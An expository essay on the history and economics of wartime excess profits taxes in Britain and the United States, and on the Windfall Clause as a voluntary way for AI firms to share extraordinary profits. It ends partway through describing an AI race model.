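# Wartime excess profits taxes as a model for sharing AI windfalls

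## What an excess profits tax is

An excess profits tax applies to the part of a company's profit above a level the law defines as normal. Many governments levied such taxes during the two world wars, often at rates of 80 percent or more. The stated aim was usually to stop firms from getting rich on the war. However, in *Excess Profit Taxes*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon (2022) judge that the main motive was the need for revenue.

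If a few AI firms come to earn extraordinary profits, an excess profits tax might be one way to share them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes how AI taxation moved within a few years from a mostly theoretical debate about "robot taxes" to bills in the US Congress. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) think that AI markets with few competitors may produce large profits of the kind an excess profits tax targets, and they mention windfall profits taxes as one way to reach them. The Windfall Clause is a voluntary alternative, under which a firm promises in advance to donate part of any enormous future profit. Judging whether the wartime tax suits AI requires knowing which profits it takes and why economists thought it could take them with little economic harm.

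### Normal return, rent and windfall

Economists split profit into two parts, the normal return and economic rent. The normal return is the risk-adjusted return an investment must earn to be worth making. Suppose savers can get 4 percent from safe government bonds and want another 4 percent for the risk of owning a factory. The normal return on the factory is then 8 percent, and nobody will build one expected to earn only 7 percent. Economic rent is whatever a firm earns above the normal return. It may come from the firm's own position, especially monopoly power, or from a location, such as an oil field that is cheap to work.

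A windfall profit is narrower than rent. It is a gain from an outside event, such as a war or a pandemic, that investors did not expect when they put their money in. If a blockade cuts off competitors and doubles the prices a trader with no market power can charge, all of the trader's rent may be windfall, whereas a monopolist in a quiet year earns rent without any windfall. Diniz Magalhães and De Lillo, in *The Return of Windfall Taxation*, borrow an example from the legal scholar Eric Kades to show that "not all rents are windfalls": a gifted athlete earns far more than it would take to keep her playing, but she trained for it and expected it. They add the example of an oil company that takes the risk of exploring and finds a rich deposit. Its high profits on the deposit are rent, but if the oil price then jumps for reasons unrelated to the company, the extra profit is a windfall.

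By this usage an AI developer that raised money on the expectation of dominating its market, and then did dominate it, would earn a great deal of rent and perhaps no windfall at all. (The Windfall Clause uses the word differently, for profits above a certain enormous size, expected or not.)

Windfalls and rent are hard to separate in practice. To measure the windfall on an oil field, a tax office would need to know what price the investors had expected, which varies by investor. Baunsgaard and Vernon (2022), in *Taxing Windfall Profits in the Energy Sector*, conclude that governments gain nothing by trying to separate them, since a tax on rent captures the windfall anyway.

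### Two ways to measure normal profit

Nobody can observe a firm's true normal return, so the wartime laws used stand-ins for it. For example, a firm with capital of 100 might have made an average profit of 12 a year before the war and now make 30.

One method, the invested-capital base, sets normal profit at a fixed percentage of the capital in the business. The Senate Finance Committee's *The Second Revenue Bill of 1940* (1940) put the figure for the United States at 8 percent. At that rate, a firm with capital of 100 and profit of 30 earns 8 free of the tax, and its excess profit is 22. The other method, the average-earnings base, sets normal profit at the firm's average earnings in earlier years. If the same firm used to earn 12 on average, its excess profit is 18.

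The gap of 4 between the two answers is the profit above 8 percent that the firm was already making in peacetime. The invested-capital base counts this as excess because it taxes any profit above what capital ordinarily needs to earn. The average-earnings base exempts it, so a firm that had overcharged its customers for years before the war could go on doing so and owe the tax only on the profit the war had added. Hebous and colleagues cite the economist George Lent, who in 1951 read the choice between the bases as one between taxing war gains and taxing high returns in general.

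The order reverses for a firm with poor past earnings. If the same firm had earned only 2 a year during the depression of the 1930s and 8 in wartime, the average-earnings base would give an excess of 6 and the invested-capital base none. Congress let each American taxpayer pick whichever method gave the smaller tax, so the law reached only profits that were excessive by both tests. In *The Concept of Excess Profits Under the Revenue Acts of 1940-42*, Shoup thought that Congress had steel and the railroads in mind when it allowed this choice. He took this as proof that Congress meant to tax war profits and did not object to monopoly profits as such.

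Each base fails for some firms. A new company has no past earnings to average. The invested-capital base fails when a company's most valuable asset was never recorded as capital. Shoup quotes an example from a 1942 Senate report, in which a company starts up in 1940, loses money for two years while it builds customer relations, and then begins to earn well. Its main asset is goodwill, and it has hardly any capital on paper, so nearly all its profit would look excessive. Congress let such companies construct a hypothetical past income, and Shoup complained that the law was turning into a case book.

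Governments still use the average-earnings base. The levy on fossil fuel companies that the European Union agreed in 2022 defined excess as any taxable profit more than 20 percent above a firm's average for 2018 to 2021 (Hebous, 2023, *Has the Time Come for Excess Profit Taxes?*). Under that rule, the example firm would have a tax-free profit of 14.4 and an excess of 15.6.

Which base is fairer depends on why high profits deserve a special tax. Diniz Magalhães and De Lillo rely on desert, arguing that a windfall owes nothing to the skill or effort of a firm's owners and managers, who can hardly complain of a sacrifice when the state takes money they never expected. This is a good argument for the average-earnings base but a much weaker one for taxing rent that a firm planned and worked for. They also consider ability to pay, the principle that those with more should contribute more. That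 principle would cover planned rents too, but it is hard to apply to companies. The economist Alfred Buehler objected in 1940 that a business has no ability to pay in any personal sense, though he still found the tax more equitable than other taxes on profits.

### The argument from efficiency

Economists have a different reason for liking the tax, and it concerns rent of every kind, deserved or not. Hebous and colleagues give it in a few lines of algebra. Write Y for a firm's revenue, W for wages and other running costs, K for its capital, δ for the fraction of capital that wears out each year, and r for the normal return. What the firm earns beyond all its costs, including the return its investors require, is

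Y − W − δK − rK.

A firm that wants this to be as large as possible keeps adding capital until the last unit brings in just enough to cover its own wear and the normal return, that is, δ + r. Now let the state take a share t of the whole expression. The firm keeps

(1 − t)(Y − W − δK − rK).

Multiplying the expression in brackets by a constant does not change the amount of capital that maximizes it. The firm therefore invests exactly as much as it would have without the tax, and pays part of the profit in tax.

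The ordinary corporate income tax works differently. It allows a deduction for wages and depreciation but none for the return that shareholders require, so the firm keeps

(1 − t)(Y − W − δK) − rK.

The last unit of capital must now earn δ + r/(1 − t), where δ is the depreciation rate, r is the normal return and t is the tax rate. The break-even return after depreciation has therefore risen from r to r/(1 − t). With a normal return of 8 percent and a tax rate of 50 percent, it rises from 8 percent to 16 percent.

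Consider a project that costs 100 and would earn 12 a year after depreciation. Without any tax it is worth doing. Under a 50 percent income tax the investors keep 6, less than the 8 they could get elsewhere, and they drop it. Under a 50 percent tax on the excess over 8, they pay 2 and keep 10, and they go ahead. (The contrast is sharpest for projects that shareholders finance. Income taxes generally let firms deduct interest, so they spare much of the normal return on borrowed money.)

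This is why a tax on rent can in principle have a very high rate. It is also an argument for using the invested-capital base. Hebous and colleagues point out that the wartime taxes with this base were an early form of what economists now call an allowance for corporate capital, a deduction equal to the normal return on all the capital invested in the firm. Belgium, Croatia and Italy have all used a similar allowance, limited to shareholders' capital, without notable administrative trouble.

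The average-earnings base in its plain form lacks this property. Suppose the example firm adds 50 of new capital that earns 8 percent, or 4 a year. Its past average is still 12, so its excess rises from 18 to 22, and the tax falls on the whole return to the new capital, including the normal part. The required pre-tax return on new investment is again r/(1 − t). Shoup describes a partial remedy in the American law of the Second World War. A firm on the average-earnings base could add 8 percent of its new capital to its tax-free profit, which in this example brings the excess back down to 18. But borrowed money did not count as new capital.

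### What has to hold

Even on the invested-capital base, the result holds only if the allowance equals the true normal return. If the law allows a rate a where investors require r, the same algebra gives a break-even return of (r − ta)/(1 − t). Suppose a risky new industry has to offer investors 20 percent and the law allows 8. At a 50 percent tax rate, projects must earn 32 percent to be worth doing. Congress made some concession to risk. By 1942 the allowed rate ran from 8 percent on the first $5 million of capital down to 5 percent on capital above $200 million. Shoup explained that risks cancel out in a large company, so a firm that drills hundreds of oil wells a year faces less risk than one that drills a single well. But the scale did not vary by industry, and Shoup thought 5 to 8 percent fell well short of what most firms in still-expanding industries expected to earn. AI developers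 would presumably also object that the allowed rate was too low.

An allowance that is too generous encourages too much investment. If investors need 8 percent and the law allows 12, the formula gives a break-even return of 4 percent. A firm with other excess profits to set the deduction against can then gain from a project that wastes capital. Tax economists call this gold-plating, which means spending more than is useful because lower taxes cover part of the cost.

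A neutral tax must also give relief for losses. Suppose a venture costs 100 and has an even chance of making 40 or losing 24 in a year. On average it earns 8, just enough to attract an investor who cares only about the average. A 50 percent tax on profit above 8 takes 16 if the venture succeeds. If the state also pays out 16 when it fails, the average stays at 8. If the state pays nothing, the average drops to zero and that investor will stay out. Hebous and colleagues say the tax remains neutral if the government refunds the tax value of losses or lets firms carry them forward with interest at the rate r. Korinek and Lockwood accept the principle but warn that equal treatment of gains and losses is difficult to put into practice. They add that a high profit after the event may only be the reward for a risk taken earlier. In the example, the successful venture's 40 percent return looks like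 rent, but when its backers invested, they could expect only the 8 percent they needed to take part.

The remaining condition is that investors expect the tax to last, and a wartime tax is inherently temporary. In an annex, Hebous and colleagues describe a firm that already earns excess profits of 100 in each of two periods and is considering a project that costs 100 and will return only 90 in today's money. Without an excess profits tax, the firm would lose 10, so it declines. With a permanent tax of 20 percent, it saves 20 in tax when it spends the money and pays 18 when the returns come in, so it still loses 8. If the tax applies only in the first period, the firm saves the 20, pays nothing later, and comes out 10 ahead on a project that destroys value. This is also gold-plating, but it happens because the firm deducts its costs at a high rate and is taxed on its income at a low one, not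 because of the allowance.

The numbers depend on the firm already having excess profits and deducting the whole outlay at once. A slower write-off would shrink the saving. A newcomer with no excess profits gets no useful deduction, so a temporary tax tilts investment toward the firms that are doing best. It is less certain that managers act on such calculations. Diniz Magalhães and De Lillo cite a survey published in 1954 in which the overwhelming majority of firms that had paid the American excess profits tax of the Korean War said it had not affected their spending on new plant. This is somewhat reassuring, although managers' accounts of their own past decisions are weak evidence.

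A tax that comes as a complete surprise cannot distort investments that firms have already made. It can only change what investors expect next time. Baunsgaard and Vernon think this does harm, because if governments bring in special taxes whenever prices rise, investors will treat the threat as one more risk. In their view, investors would do better under a permanent tax on rent that they can take into account from the start.

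A permanent tax, however, cannot use the average-earnings base. Palanský and Tuinsma (2026), in *Taxing windfall profits in the energy sector*, explain that the reference years either become outdated or, if the law keeps updating them, begin to include the profits the tax was meant to catch. They prefer a fixed rate of return and say that choosing the rate is a political decision. They used a threshold of 10 percent of assets to estimate the effects of a permanent tax on Czech energy companies. At that threshold, roughly one company in three would owe the tax in ordinary years.

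## The taxes of the two world wars, 1915 to 1953

Denmark and Sweden, both neutral, introduced the first of these taxes in May and June 1915, when their exporters were making fortunes selling butter and iron to Germany. The Danish version, popularly known as the "stew tax", took between 8 and 20 percent of a firm's profits above a normal level, which was either its average profit for the three years before the war or 5 percent of its assets. Hebous and colleagues report that 22 countries adopted some kind of excess profits tax early in the war.

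Denmark exempted firms whose profits did not come from the war. The German city of Bremen presumed that all excess profits came from the war unless the firm proved otherwise. *Innovation and pragmatism in tax design*, Billings and Oats's history of the British tax, explains that governments soon found "war profits" too hard to define. Most switched to taxing any profit above a pre-war or normal standard, whatever its cause.

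### Britain's Excess Profits Duty

Britain taxed arms makers first. In March 1915 trade union leaders agreed to recommend that munitions workers give up the right to strike in exchange for limits on their employers' profits. From July a munitions levy took all profit above 120 percent of a firm's pre-war level. The Excess Profits Duty, which became law in December, covered nearly all other trades, though farming and the professions were exempt. A firm's standard, the baseline for measuring its excess profit, was its average profit in whichever two of the last three pre-war years it chose. A firm with low pre-war profits, or no pre-war record, could instead use a percentage of its capital, normally 6 percent for a company and 7 percent for other businesses.

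The rate started at 50 percent, rose to 60 percent in 1916 and 80 percent for 1917 and 1918, fell to 40 percent for 1919, and returned to 60 percent from 1920 until the duty ended. TaxWatch's *Wars, taxes, and excess profits* (2020) gives the end date as 1921, while Hebous and colleagues give 1926. The history by Billings and Oats explains both dates. Each firm owed the duty for seven years from the start of its first taxed accounting period, so for most firms liability ran out between the summers of 1920 and 1921. Parliament formally abolished the duty in the Finance Act of 1926.

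### The American taxes of 1917 to 1921

Congress passed an 8 percent tax in March 1917, shortly before the United States entered the war. In October the *War Revenue Act* (1917) replaced it with a tax whose rates rose from 20 percent to 60 percent, with the top rate applying to income above 33 percent of invested capital. A corporation could first deduct $3,000 plus 7 to 9 percent of its capital, depending on its pre-war rate of return.

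The government was divided over what to measure excess profits against. Tax Notes recounts that Claude Kitchin, who chaired the tax-writing committee of the House of Representatives, wanted to use capital because he hoped to keep the tax in peacetime as a check on monopoly. The Treasury preferred pre-war earnings. One of its lawyers, Russell Leffingwell, accepted that nobody should profit greatly from the war but objected that a tax on high returns "exempts capital and burdens brains, ability and energy".

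The Revenue Act of 1918, which became law in February 1919, combined two competing proposals, an excess-profits tax and a war-profits tax. The excess-profits tax exempted $3,000 plus 8 percent of capital. It took 30 percent of income between that exemption and 20 percent of capital, and 65 percent of income above that. The war-profits tax exempted $3,000 plus the firm's average income for 1911 to 1913, adjusted for changes in capital, and took 80 percent of the rest. Each corporation owed whichever tax was larger.

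Suppose two corporations each had capital of $1 million throughout and earned $300,000 in 1918. Each pays the larger of two taxes, and the excess-profits tax is $100,100 for both. If one had averaged $120,000 in profits before the war, its war-profits tax is $141,600, so it pays that. If the other had averaged $250,000, its war-profits tax is only $37,600, so it pays the $100,100. High pre-war profits could not reduce a firm's bill below the excess-profits tax, but they could in the next war, when Congress let taxpayers choose the smaller tax.

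The 80 percent tax lasted a single year. The Senate Finance Committee's *Revenue Bill of 1918* (1918) argued that the profits of 1918 were largely war profits, "now in the pocket of the taxpayer", and should be taxed before their owners spent or reinvested them. It argued that new business in 1919 was entitled to go forward without such a burden. From 1919 onward the act kept only the capital-based tax, at 20 and 40 percent, except on income from wartime government contracts. Congress repealed the capital-based tax in 1921.

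### The argument from shared sacrifice

Supporters of these taxes argued that the war and the public spending on it had created the profits, while other people were losing their lives or their living standards. In 1917 the Senate Finance Committee pointed to nearly $3 billion of war profits in corporate tax returns. In Britain, conscription and much higher income taxes strengthened the demand for a 100 percent rate on companies. Sir Kingsley Wood, the finance minister, told Parliament in 1941 that his tax was meant for "taking the profit out of war" while the whole nation had to make sacrifices.

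Even taxpayers largely accepted the idea behind these taxes. Writing as an adviser to the National Association of Manufacturers, an American business lobby, Douglas said in *Excess Profits Taxation and the Taxpayer* that, to the best of his knowledge, no business executive opposed the principle of returning exorbitant war profits to the government.

But the argument covers only gains that the war produced, which is why Leffingwell could support one American tax and reject the other. Governments also applied the argument unevenly. According to an unsigned British official note of 1915, higher food prices were raising the Church's income from tithes, which the proposed tax would not touch. The duty did not satisfy the public either. In 1917, with the rate at 60 percent and then 80 percent, an official commission on industrial unrest still found strong resentment of profiteering.

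### The Second World War and Korea

Britain again taxed arms firms first, at 60 percent, and extended the tax to other companies in the autumn of 1939. In May 1940 it raised the rate to 100 percent. To meet objections, the government promised to refund 20 percent of the tax after the war, on conditions it did not yet specify. Josiah Stamp, the official who had designed the duty of 1915, fiercely criticized the 100 percent rate, and the economist John Maynard Keynes supported him.

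The American tax of 1940 started with graduated rates. Congress replaced them with a flat 90 percent rate in 1942 and later raised it to 95 percent. A company could exempt either 95 percent of its average earnings for 1936 to 1939 or a percentage of its capital. The law capped a company's combined income and excess profits taxes at 80 percent of its income, and a post-war credit returned 10 percent of the excess profits tax. According to Hodge's *The History of Excess Profits Taxes*, the credit lowered the top rate to 85.5 percent. Congress repealed the tax in the Revenue Act of 1945.

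The order in which companies calculated their income and excess profits taxes made a large difference to revenue. In 1940 companies subtracted their ordinary income tax before working out their excess profits. From 1941 they calculated the excess profits tax first and paid income tax on what remained. Shoup attributed much of the increase in the excess profits tax's yield, from $164 million in fiscal year 1941 to $1.6 billion in 1942, to this change.

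Congress revived the tax for the Korean War in 1950 and let it lapse at the end of 1953. Taxpayers could again choose their base. The Tax Foundation's *Financing Defense*, a 1950 pamphlet against the revival, argued that the country faced a military build-up that might last a decade or longer and would need every incentive to produce. The foundation proposed a moderate "defense tax" on all business earnings instead. It would have relied on renegotiation, in which officials reopened the prices of government contracts, to deal with excessive profits on defense orders.

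### What the taxes raised and what firms kept

The British duty brought in 24 percent of government revenue in the tax year 1916/17 and 32 percent in 1918/19, almost as much as the income taxes on individuals and businesses. But total revenue covered only about a third of government spending in 1918/19, so the duty paid for roughly a ninth of that spending. Borrowing covered most of the rest. In the United States, the excess profits tax supplied about 22 percent of federal receipts in 1943.

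British profits still rose steeply. Hebous and colleagues cite estimates by the historian A. J. Arnold that the average pre-tax return on shareholders' capital rose from 10.14 percent in 1910–1914 to 25.78 percent in 1915–1918. The after-tax return rose from 9.77 to 14.8 percent. By this measure, taxes took about two thirds of the increase, but shareholders' after-tax return was still about one and a half times its prewar level.

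The remainder may not all have been profiteering. British retail prices doubled between 1913 and 1918, and a return on capital looks high when the accounts record the profit in wartime pounds and much of the capital at pre-war prices. An average also hides the difference between a shipowner who charged the highest price he could get and a factory that ran at full capacity. In a separate study, Arnold used the internal accounts of 30 listed British companies for 1913 to 1924 and concluded that, after allowing for inflation and the post-war slump, the benefit of wartime profits to business was illusory. This is the most systematic study that Billings and Oats know of, but 30 companies are a small sample.

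The pattern was similar in the United States. Keith and Brown estimated in *The Impact and Burden of Wartime Corporation Taxes* that corporate income rose from $5.3 billion in 1939 to $19 billion in 1942 before tax, and from $4 billion to $7.4 billion after tax. Companies therefore kept about a quarter of the increase.

These numbers don't measure how much firms would have invested without the tax. The firms that paid the most tax often had the most war orders, so they had reason to expand anyway. Governments were also rationing labor and materials.

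### Valuing capital and goodwill

A tax that exempts profits up to a percentage of capital gives firms a reason to overstate their capital. A Treasury study found that large American corporations had done this under the 1917 law, leaving small businesses with a relatively heavier burden. Congress responded by defining capital strictly in the 1918 act, which counted what shareholders had paid in and the profits the firm had retained, and limited patents, goodwill and other intangible property to 25 percent of the company's share capital.

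The treatment of goodwill penalized firms that had built a reputation instead of buying one. The Tax Foundation (1940) complained that goodwill from years of steady earnings went uncounted even though investors had paid for it in the share price. In the Second World War Congress dropped the limit on intangibles, but the change helped only firms that had goodwill on their books.

Historical cost could also be too generous. Shoup gives the example of a corporation that had raised $25 million from shareholders and lost $15 million of it. Its assets were worth $10 million, but for tax purposes its capital was still $25 million. The wartime scale of percentages therefore allowed it a tax-free profit of $1.65 million a year. If it transferred its assets to a new corporation, the capital would fall to $10 million and the tax-free profit to $750,000. Shoup saw some evidence that companies were putting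 off important reorganizations for this reason.

### Firms with a short or unlucky past

In 1940 the House of Representatives wanted to require all new American firms to calculate their exempt profit as a percentage of their capital, as the Senate Finance Committee's *The Second Revenue Bills of 1940* (1940) records. That would have done little for a company in one official example, which began in 1941 with a leased plant worth $1 million and $40,000 of its own money. At 8 percent, only $3,200 of its profit would have been exempt from the excess profits tax.

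Congress devised a formula for firms that were already growing before the war. It took a firm's average income in the last two base years and added half the amount by which that exceeded its average in the first two. A firm that earned 8, 10, 10 and 14 could therefore claim 13.5 as its past income instead of the plain average of 10.5. The result could not exceed the firm's income in its best base year. In early returns for 1941, just over half of the firms on the earnings base used the formula.

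Other firms had had bad luck in the base years. Section 722 of the tax code, which Congress greatly expanded in 1942, let them replace their actual past earnings with a "fair and just amount representing normal earnings". Official examples included a company that had suffered a fire or flood, a snuff maker that had switched to cigars, and a distillery whose whisky was still aging during the base years. The leased plant also qualified. The taxpayer had to prove the case, but the law gave no definite standard for the hypothetical income. Shoup pointed out that a flood might only have delayed a firm's sales until later in the base period, and that price wars are normal in many industries over a long enough period. To settle a claim, officials might have to estimate how a firm would have done in the base years with its new product and new managers.

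Britain handled hardship industry by industry. A Board of Referees, made up of experienced businessmen, could raise the percentage of capital that a whole trade was allowed, and it did so or set special rates for about 150 trades or industries. The Board did not take individual cases, which made the process quicker but meant that a firm got no help from the Board with problems that the rest of its trade did not share.

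Shoup thought taxpayers should accept some rough justice of this kind, provided the rate stayed well below 100 percent. He warned that at 90 or 100 percent, a complicated tax without special relief would almost surely ruin somebody. He thought a much lower rate, with better general standards, might conceivably make the tax workable in peacetime. For the Korean War, Congress tried to narrow the discretion. The Senate Finance Committee listed specific grounds for relief, such as new products, added capacity and depressed industries, along with separate rules for new and growing firms.

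### Waste and weak incentives

A high tax rate makes spending cheap. Keith and Brown calculated that a dollar of advertising cost a company 81 cents after tax in 1939, but only 19 cents in 1942 if the company was in the excess profits bracket, because most of the money would otherwise have gone in tax. For the same reason, companies resisted wage demands less and found generous legal fees easier to justify.

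Keith and Brown, who both worked at the Treasury, nevertheless doubted that waste would spread far. Managers had to think about competing after the war, and many cared about profits before tax or took pride in running an efficient plant. Government buyers also checked costs. A 1942 rule let companies carry losses and unused exemptions back to earlier years and reclaim tax. If a company's profits later collapsed, the carryback could wipe out its wartime excess, and a dollar it had spent on advertising would really have cost it 60 cents. In 1943 it was too early to test these effects.

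Britain's munitions levy, charged at 100 percent, had yielded about £4.5 million by March 1917, against about £135 million from the Excess Profits Duty, although the levy applied to some of the most profitable firms in the country. Tax officials blamed firms' lack of incentive at that rate and the concessions that the Ministry of Munitions had made to keep production going. But the ministry was also poor at collecting the tax, with some 58,000 contractors' accounts still unsettled in June 1919, so the low yield was not due to the rate alone.

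In January 1918 Stamp advised the cabinet that even 80 percent was probably above the rate that would raise the most money. The cabinet kept the rate at 80 percent. Some firms were already struggling with it. Contractors were using money they owed in tax to extend their plants, and officials had to make special arrangements for about 20 companies, mainly in mining. In the Second World War, refunds gave firms a stake in their extra profits even at very high tax rates, but the money would arrive too late to pay for wartime expansion.

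### Delay and avoidance

A temporary tax gives firms a reason to move profit from one year to another. British firms drew up short interim accounts when that lowered the duty, and they argued over the value of their stocks. Some that had fought before the war to reduce their taxable income now asked the tax office to raise the pre-war figure, since a higher pre-war profit meant a smaller excess. Others bought businesses that had prospered before 1914 and struggled since, to add the old profits to their own pre-war standard. When the rate fell to 40 percent in 1919, some firms postponed income in the hope that the duty would soon end, but then had to pay 60 percent. Stamp's answer was to make rule changes retroactive, so that firms couldn't adjust their accounts in advance.

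It was harder to prevent firms from moving abroad. In 1916 three jute manufacturers from Dundee told Stamp that they felt obliged to consider moving to India, where most of their competitors were registered and owed no duty. Stamp and a colleague advised against a general exemption. They preferred to leave the anomaly alone and let the worst-affected firms seek their own remedies, because this would cost the government least.

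Avoidance and relief together reduced the potential yield substantially. The economists Hicks, Hicks and Rostas calculated in 1941 that the duty's effective rate had been 34 percent, against an average legal rate of 63 percent. Collection was fairly prompt during the war. By December 1917 the tax office had collected £166 million of the £179.5 million it had assessed in England and Wales on firms outside the munitions scheme. The disputed remainder took much longer to collect, and payments were still arriving fifteen years after repeal.

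### The case for repeal

American Treasury secretaries in both eras wanted to end the tax. Carter Glass wrote in 1919 that it encouraged waste, discouraged new ventures and entrenched the monopolies of old ones. In 1945 Fred Vinson called it the tax that most impeded the return to peacetime production. He also rejected the idea of separating normal profits from excessive ones, because they look alike and "there is no chemical reagent to distinguish them". T. S. Adams, a Yale economist who had advised the government on the first American tax, found it "wonderfully productive" and better than borrowing the same amount, but not worth preserving for its own sake.

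Billings and Oats concede most of the defects but still judge the British duty "surprisingly successful". It raised enormous sums under great uncertainty, and business found it more acceptable than a one-off tax on wealth, the main alternative under discussion. Their view is compatible with much of what Glass and Vinson said, because both secretaries were mainly concerned with the tax's effects in peacetime.

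The British duty also had administrative advantages that the American tax of the First World War lacked. The Inland Revenue, Britain's tax office, had run an income tax for decades and already held pre-war profit figures for most of the firms it needed to assess. British definitions of capital stayed fairly stable, while Congress kept rewriting the American ones. A 1920 American Economic Association study compared the British administration favorably with the American.

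## The Windfall Clause and other voluntary commitments, 2014 to 2026

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that AI firms could promise to share any profits above a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, with all of humanity. Shareholders would keep everything up to that ceiling. A firm could then stay commercial while accepting that AI far more capable than people should benefit everyone.

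*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea as a contract between the firm and a separate body, the distributor, which would receive the donated profits and spend them or pass them on. The report focuses mainly on a future in which AI replaces much human labor and the shareholders of a few firms collect most of the gains. O'Keefe and colleagues offered the Clause for discussion and were not very confident that firms should adopt it.

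### What a signatory would owe

Bostrom's version takes everything above the ceiling, so a firm that reached it would have no reason to earn more. Britain's munitions levy had the same defect. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories always to gain from higher profits, so their illustrative windfall function, which sets what a firm owes, works like income tax brackets. The brackets are based on annual pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the world economy's total output, so the thresholds rise as the economy grows.

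The report gives the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate on this slice | Size of the slice | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | 0 percent | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
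| Above 10 percent | 50 percent | None | $0 |

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of the profit. In 2018 Saudi Aramco, the only company above the lowest threshold, earned about $111 billion and would have owed roughly $250 million. The 1 percent bracket is meant to get firms and distributors used to the arrangement while little money is at stake. Early payments would also make it harder for a firm to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

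The function doesn't depend on a firm's capital or past earnings and, unlike an excess profits tax, doesn't exempt a normal return. A very large company with ordinary returns could owe money, while a small one that made ten times its capital every year would owe nothing.

### Why a firm might sign

The main argument is that the promise costs very little when a windfall is unlikely and far away. Suppose a firm in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, and would then owe $488 billion every year forever. O'Keefe and colleagues discount future payments by 10 percent a year, about the cost of capital for internet software firms, by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay. The payments are then worth $64.9 billion in 2019 if the windfall is certain, and $649 million at a 1 percent chance. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1 billion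 at a 1 percent chance. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414 million that year, also in 2010 dollars.

The cost rises quickly as a windfall gets closer. By the report's method, a 10 percent chance of the same payments starting in ten years would cost about $170 billion. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive.

In return, a firm could expect goodwill from customers and an advantage in hiring. The report cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than firms with a poor one, though such firms may differ in other ways. A signatory might also face less political risk. If AI caused mass unemployment while a few companies grew very rich, governments might tax those companies heavily or seize them, and might go easier on a firm that had already promised to share. These benefits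 would start at signing, long before any large payment.

The firm may not be able to have both the low cost and the goodwill, because a promise that costs shareholders almost nothing may not impress employees or governments much. O'Keefe and colleagues do answer a related objection, that a cheap promise cannot have large public benefits. They argue that shareholders discount distant payments steeply, but the public should not discount a lasting concentration of wealth and power in the same way. People might also worry less about AI as soon as they knew the promise existed.

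### The legal case in Delaware

Many large American corporations are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's best interests. Courts there accept charitable gifts of a "reasonable" size, using the federal limit on tax deductions for such gifts as a guide. The report gives this limit as 10 percent of a company's taxable income. The $488 billion payment would come close to that limit, and the payment on a bigger windfall would exceed it.

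O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the firm made it. They compare the promise to stock options. In 2005 Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year. Pay of $5.3 billion would have been absurd for so small a company, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

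Shareholders would also have limited time to object, since Delaware courts generally allow such claims for three years from the signing of the contract, and later payments do not restart that period. The report concedes that a court might depart from precedent because the contract is so unusual. The defense would also be weaker if directors signed when a windfall was imminent, because they would know they were giving away a very large sum.

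### Evasion and enforcement

A signatory might try to book its profits in a subsidiary that had not signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues propose binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. This is simpler than taxing a multinational, because the country where the profit is booked doesn't matter.

Selling the AI business to a firm that has not signed is harder to rule out. The report argues that a sale would not help, because the Clause would apply to the sale price as profit. Suppose the business is worth $3 trillion and the Clause would take two thirds of that. A seller that accepted less than $3 trillion would leave both its shareholders and the distributor worse off. But this assumes a price high enough to trigger the Clause. A firm that sold early, while a windfall was still unlikely, might get a price below the lowest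 threshold and owe nothing, and the buyer would keep all of any later windfall.

The Clause could also drive investors to competitors that have not signed. In the top bracket, it would raise the return a new project must earn, as a 50 percent income tax does. O’Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in shares instead of cash. The firm could then raise money by selling preferred shares, whose owners would have a claim on the windfall ahead of the distributor. This would protect new investors, but the more preferred shares the firm sold, the less would be left to give away. They accept that the Clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives.

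Even a well-drafted contract may fail if a signatory badly wants to escape it. In a 2020 critique, later published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike argued that a firm with annual profits of $11 trillion could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to get out of the Clause for a single year. That figure fits a clause like Bostrom's, which takes everything above $1 trillion. Under the illustrative function, with the world economy of the 2060 example, the firm would owe about $1.7 trillion, which is still a very large incentive to litigate. In a comment on Leike's critique, Brad West objected that legal spending has diminishing returns, because once a firm has hired the best lawyers, the result depends on the judge and the evidence.

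However, a firm that rich might do more than hire lawyers, and O'Keefe and colleagues list bribery and threats against judges and lawmakers among the dangers. Their suggestions include making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor a stake in the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in court. They admit that the Clause cannot secure the rule of law by itself.

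Even if the distributor won its case, it might not get all the money. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, part of a series on the Clause in common law countries, warns that satisfactory remedies for a breach are lacking. The 2020 report hints at the difficulty in American law. Courts can enforce a promise to donate even when the donor gets nothing in return, but they may limit the award to what the recipient spent in reliance on the promise. A distributor that had spent $10 million getting ready might then recover $10 million instead of $488 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues think this unlikely. They cite an old California case in which the court enforced a promise of $2,000 in full, although the recipient had spent only about $1,500. They also suggest giving the distributor duties of its own, such as publicizing the firm's donations, so that the Clause would count as an ordinary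 contract.

### Could the Clause make AI development safer?

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Clause to share wealth. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) found that the Clause might also reduce the pressure on competing firms to neglect safety. The paper extended a model of an AI race by Armstrong and others. Each firm has a capability, which determines how fast it can develop the technology, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If there is no disaster, a firm receives 1 if it wins and 1 − e if a rival wins, where e measures how much the firm minds losing.

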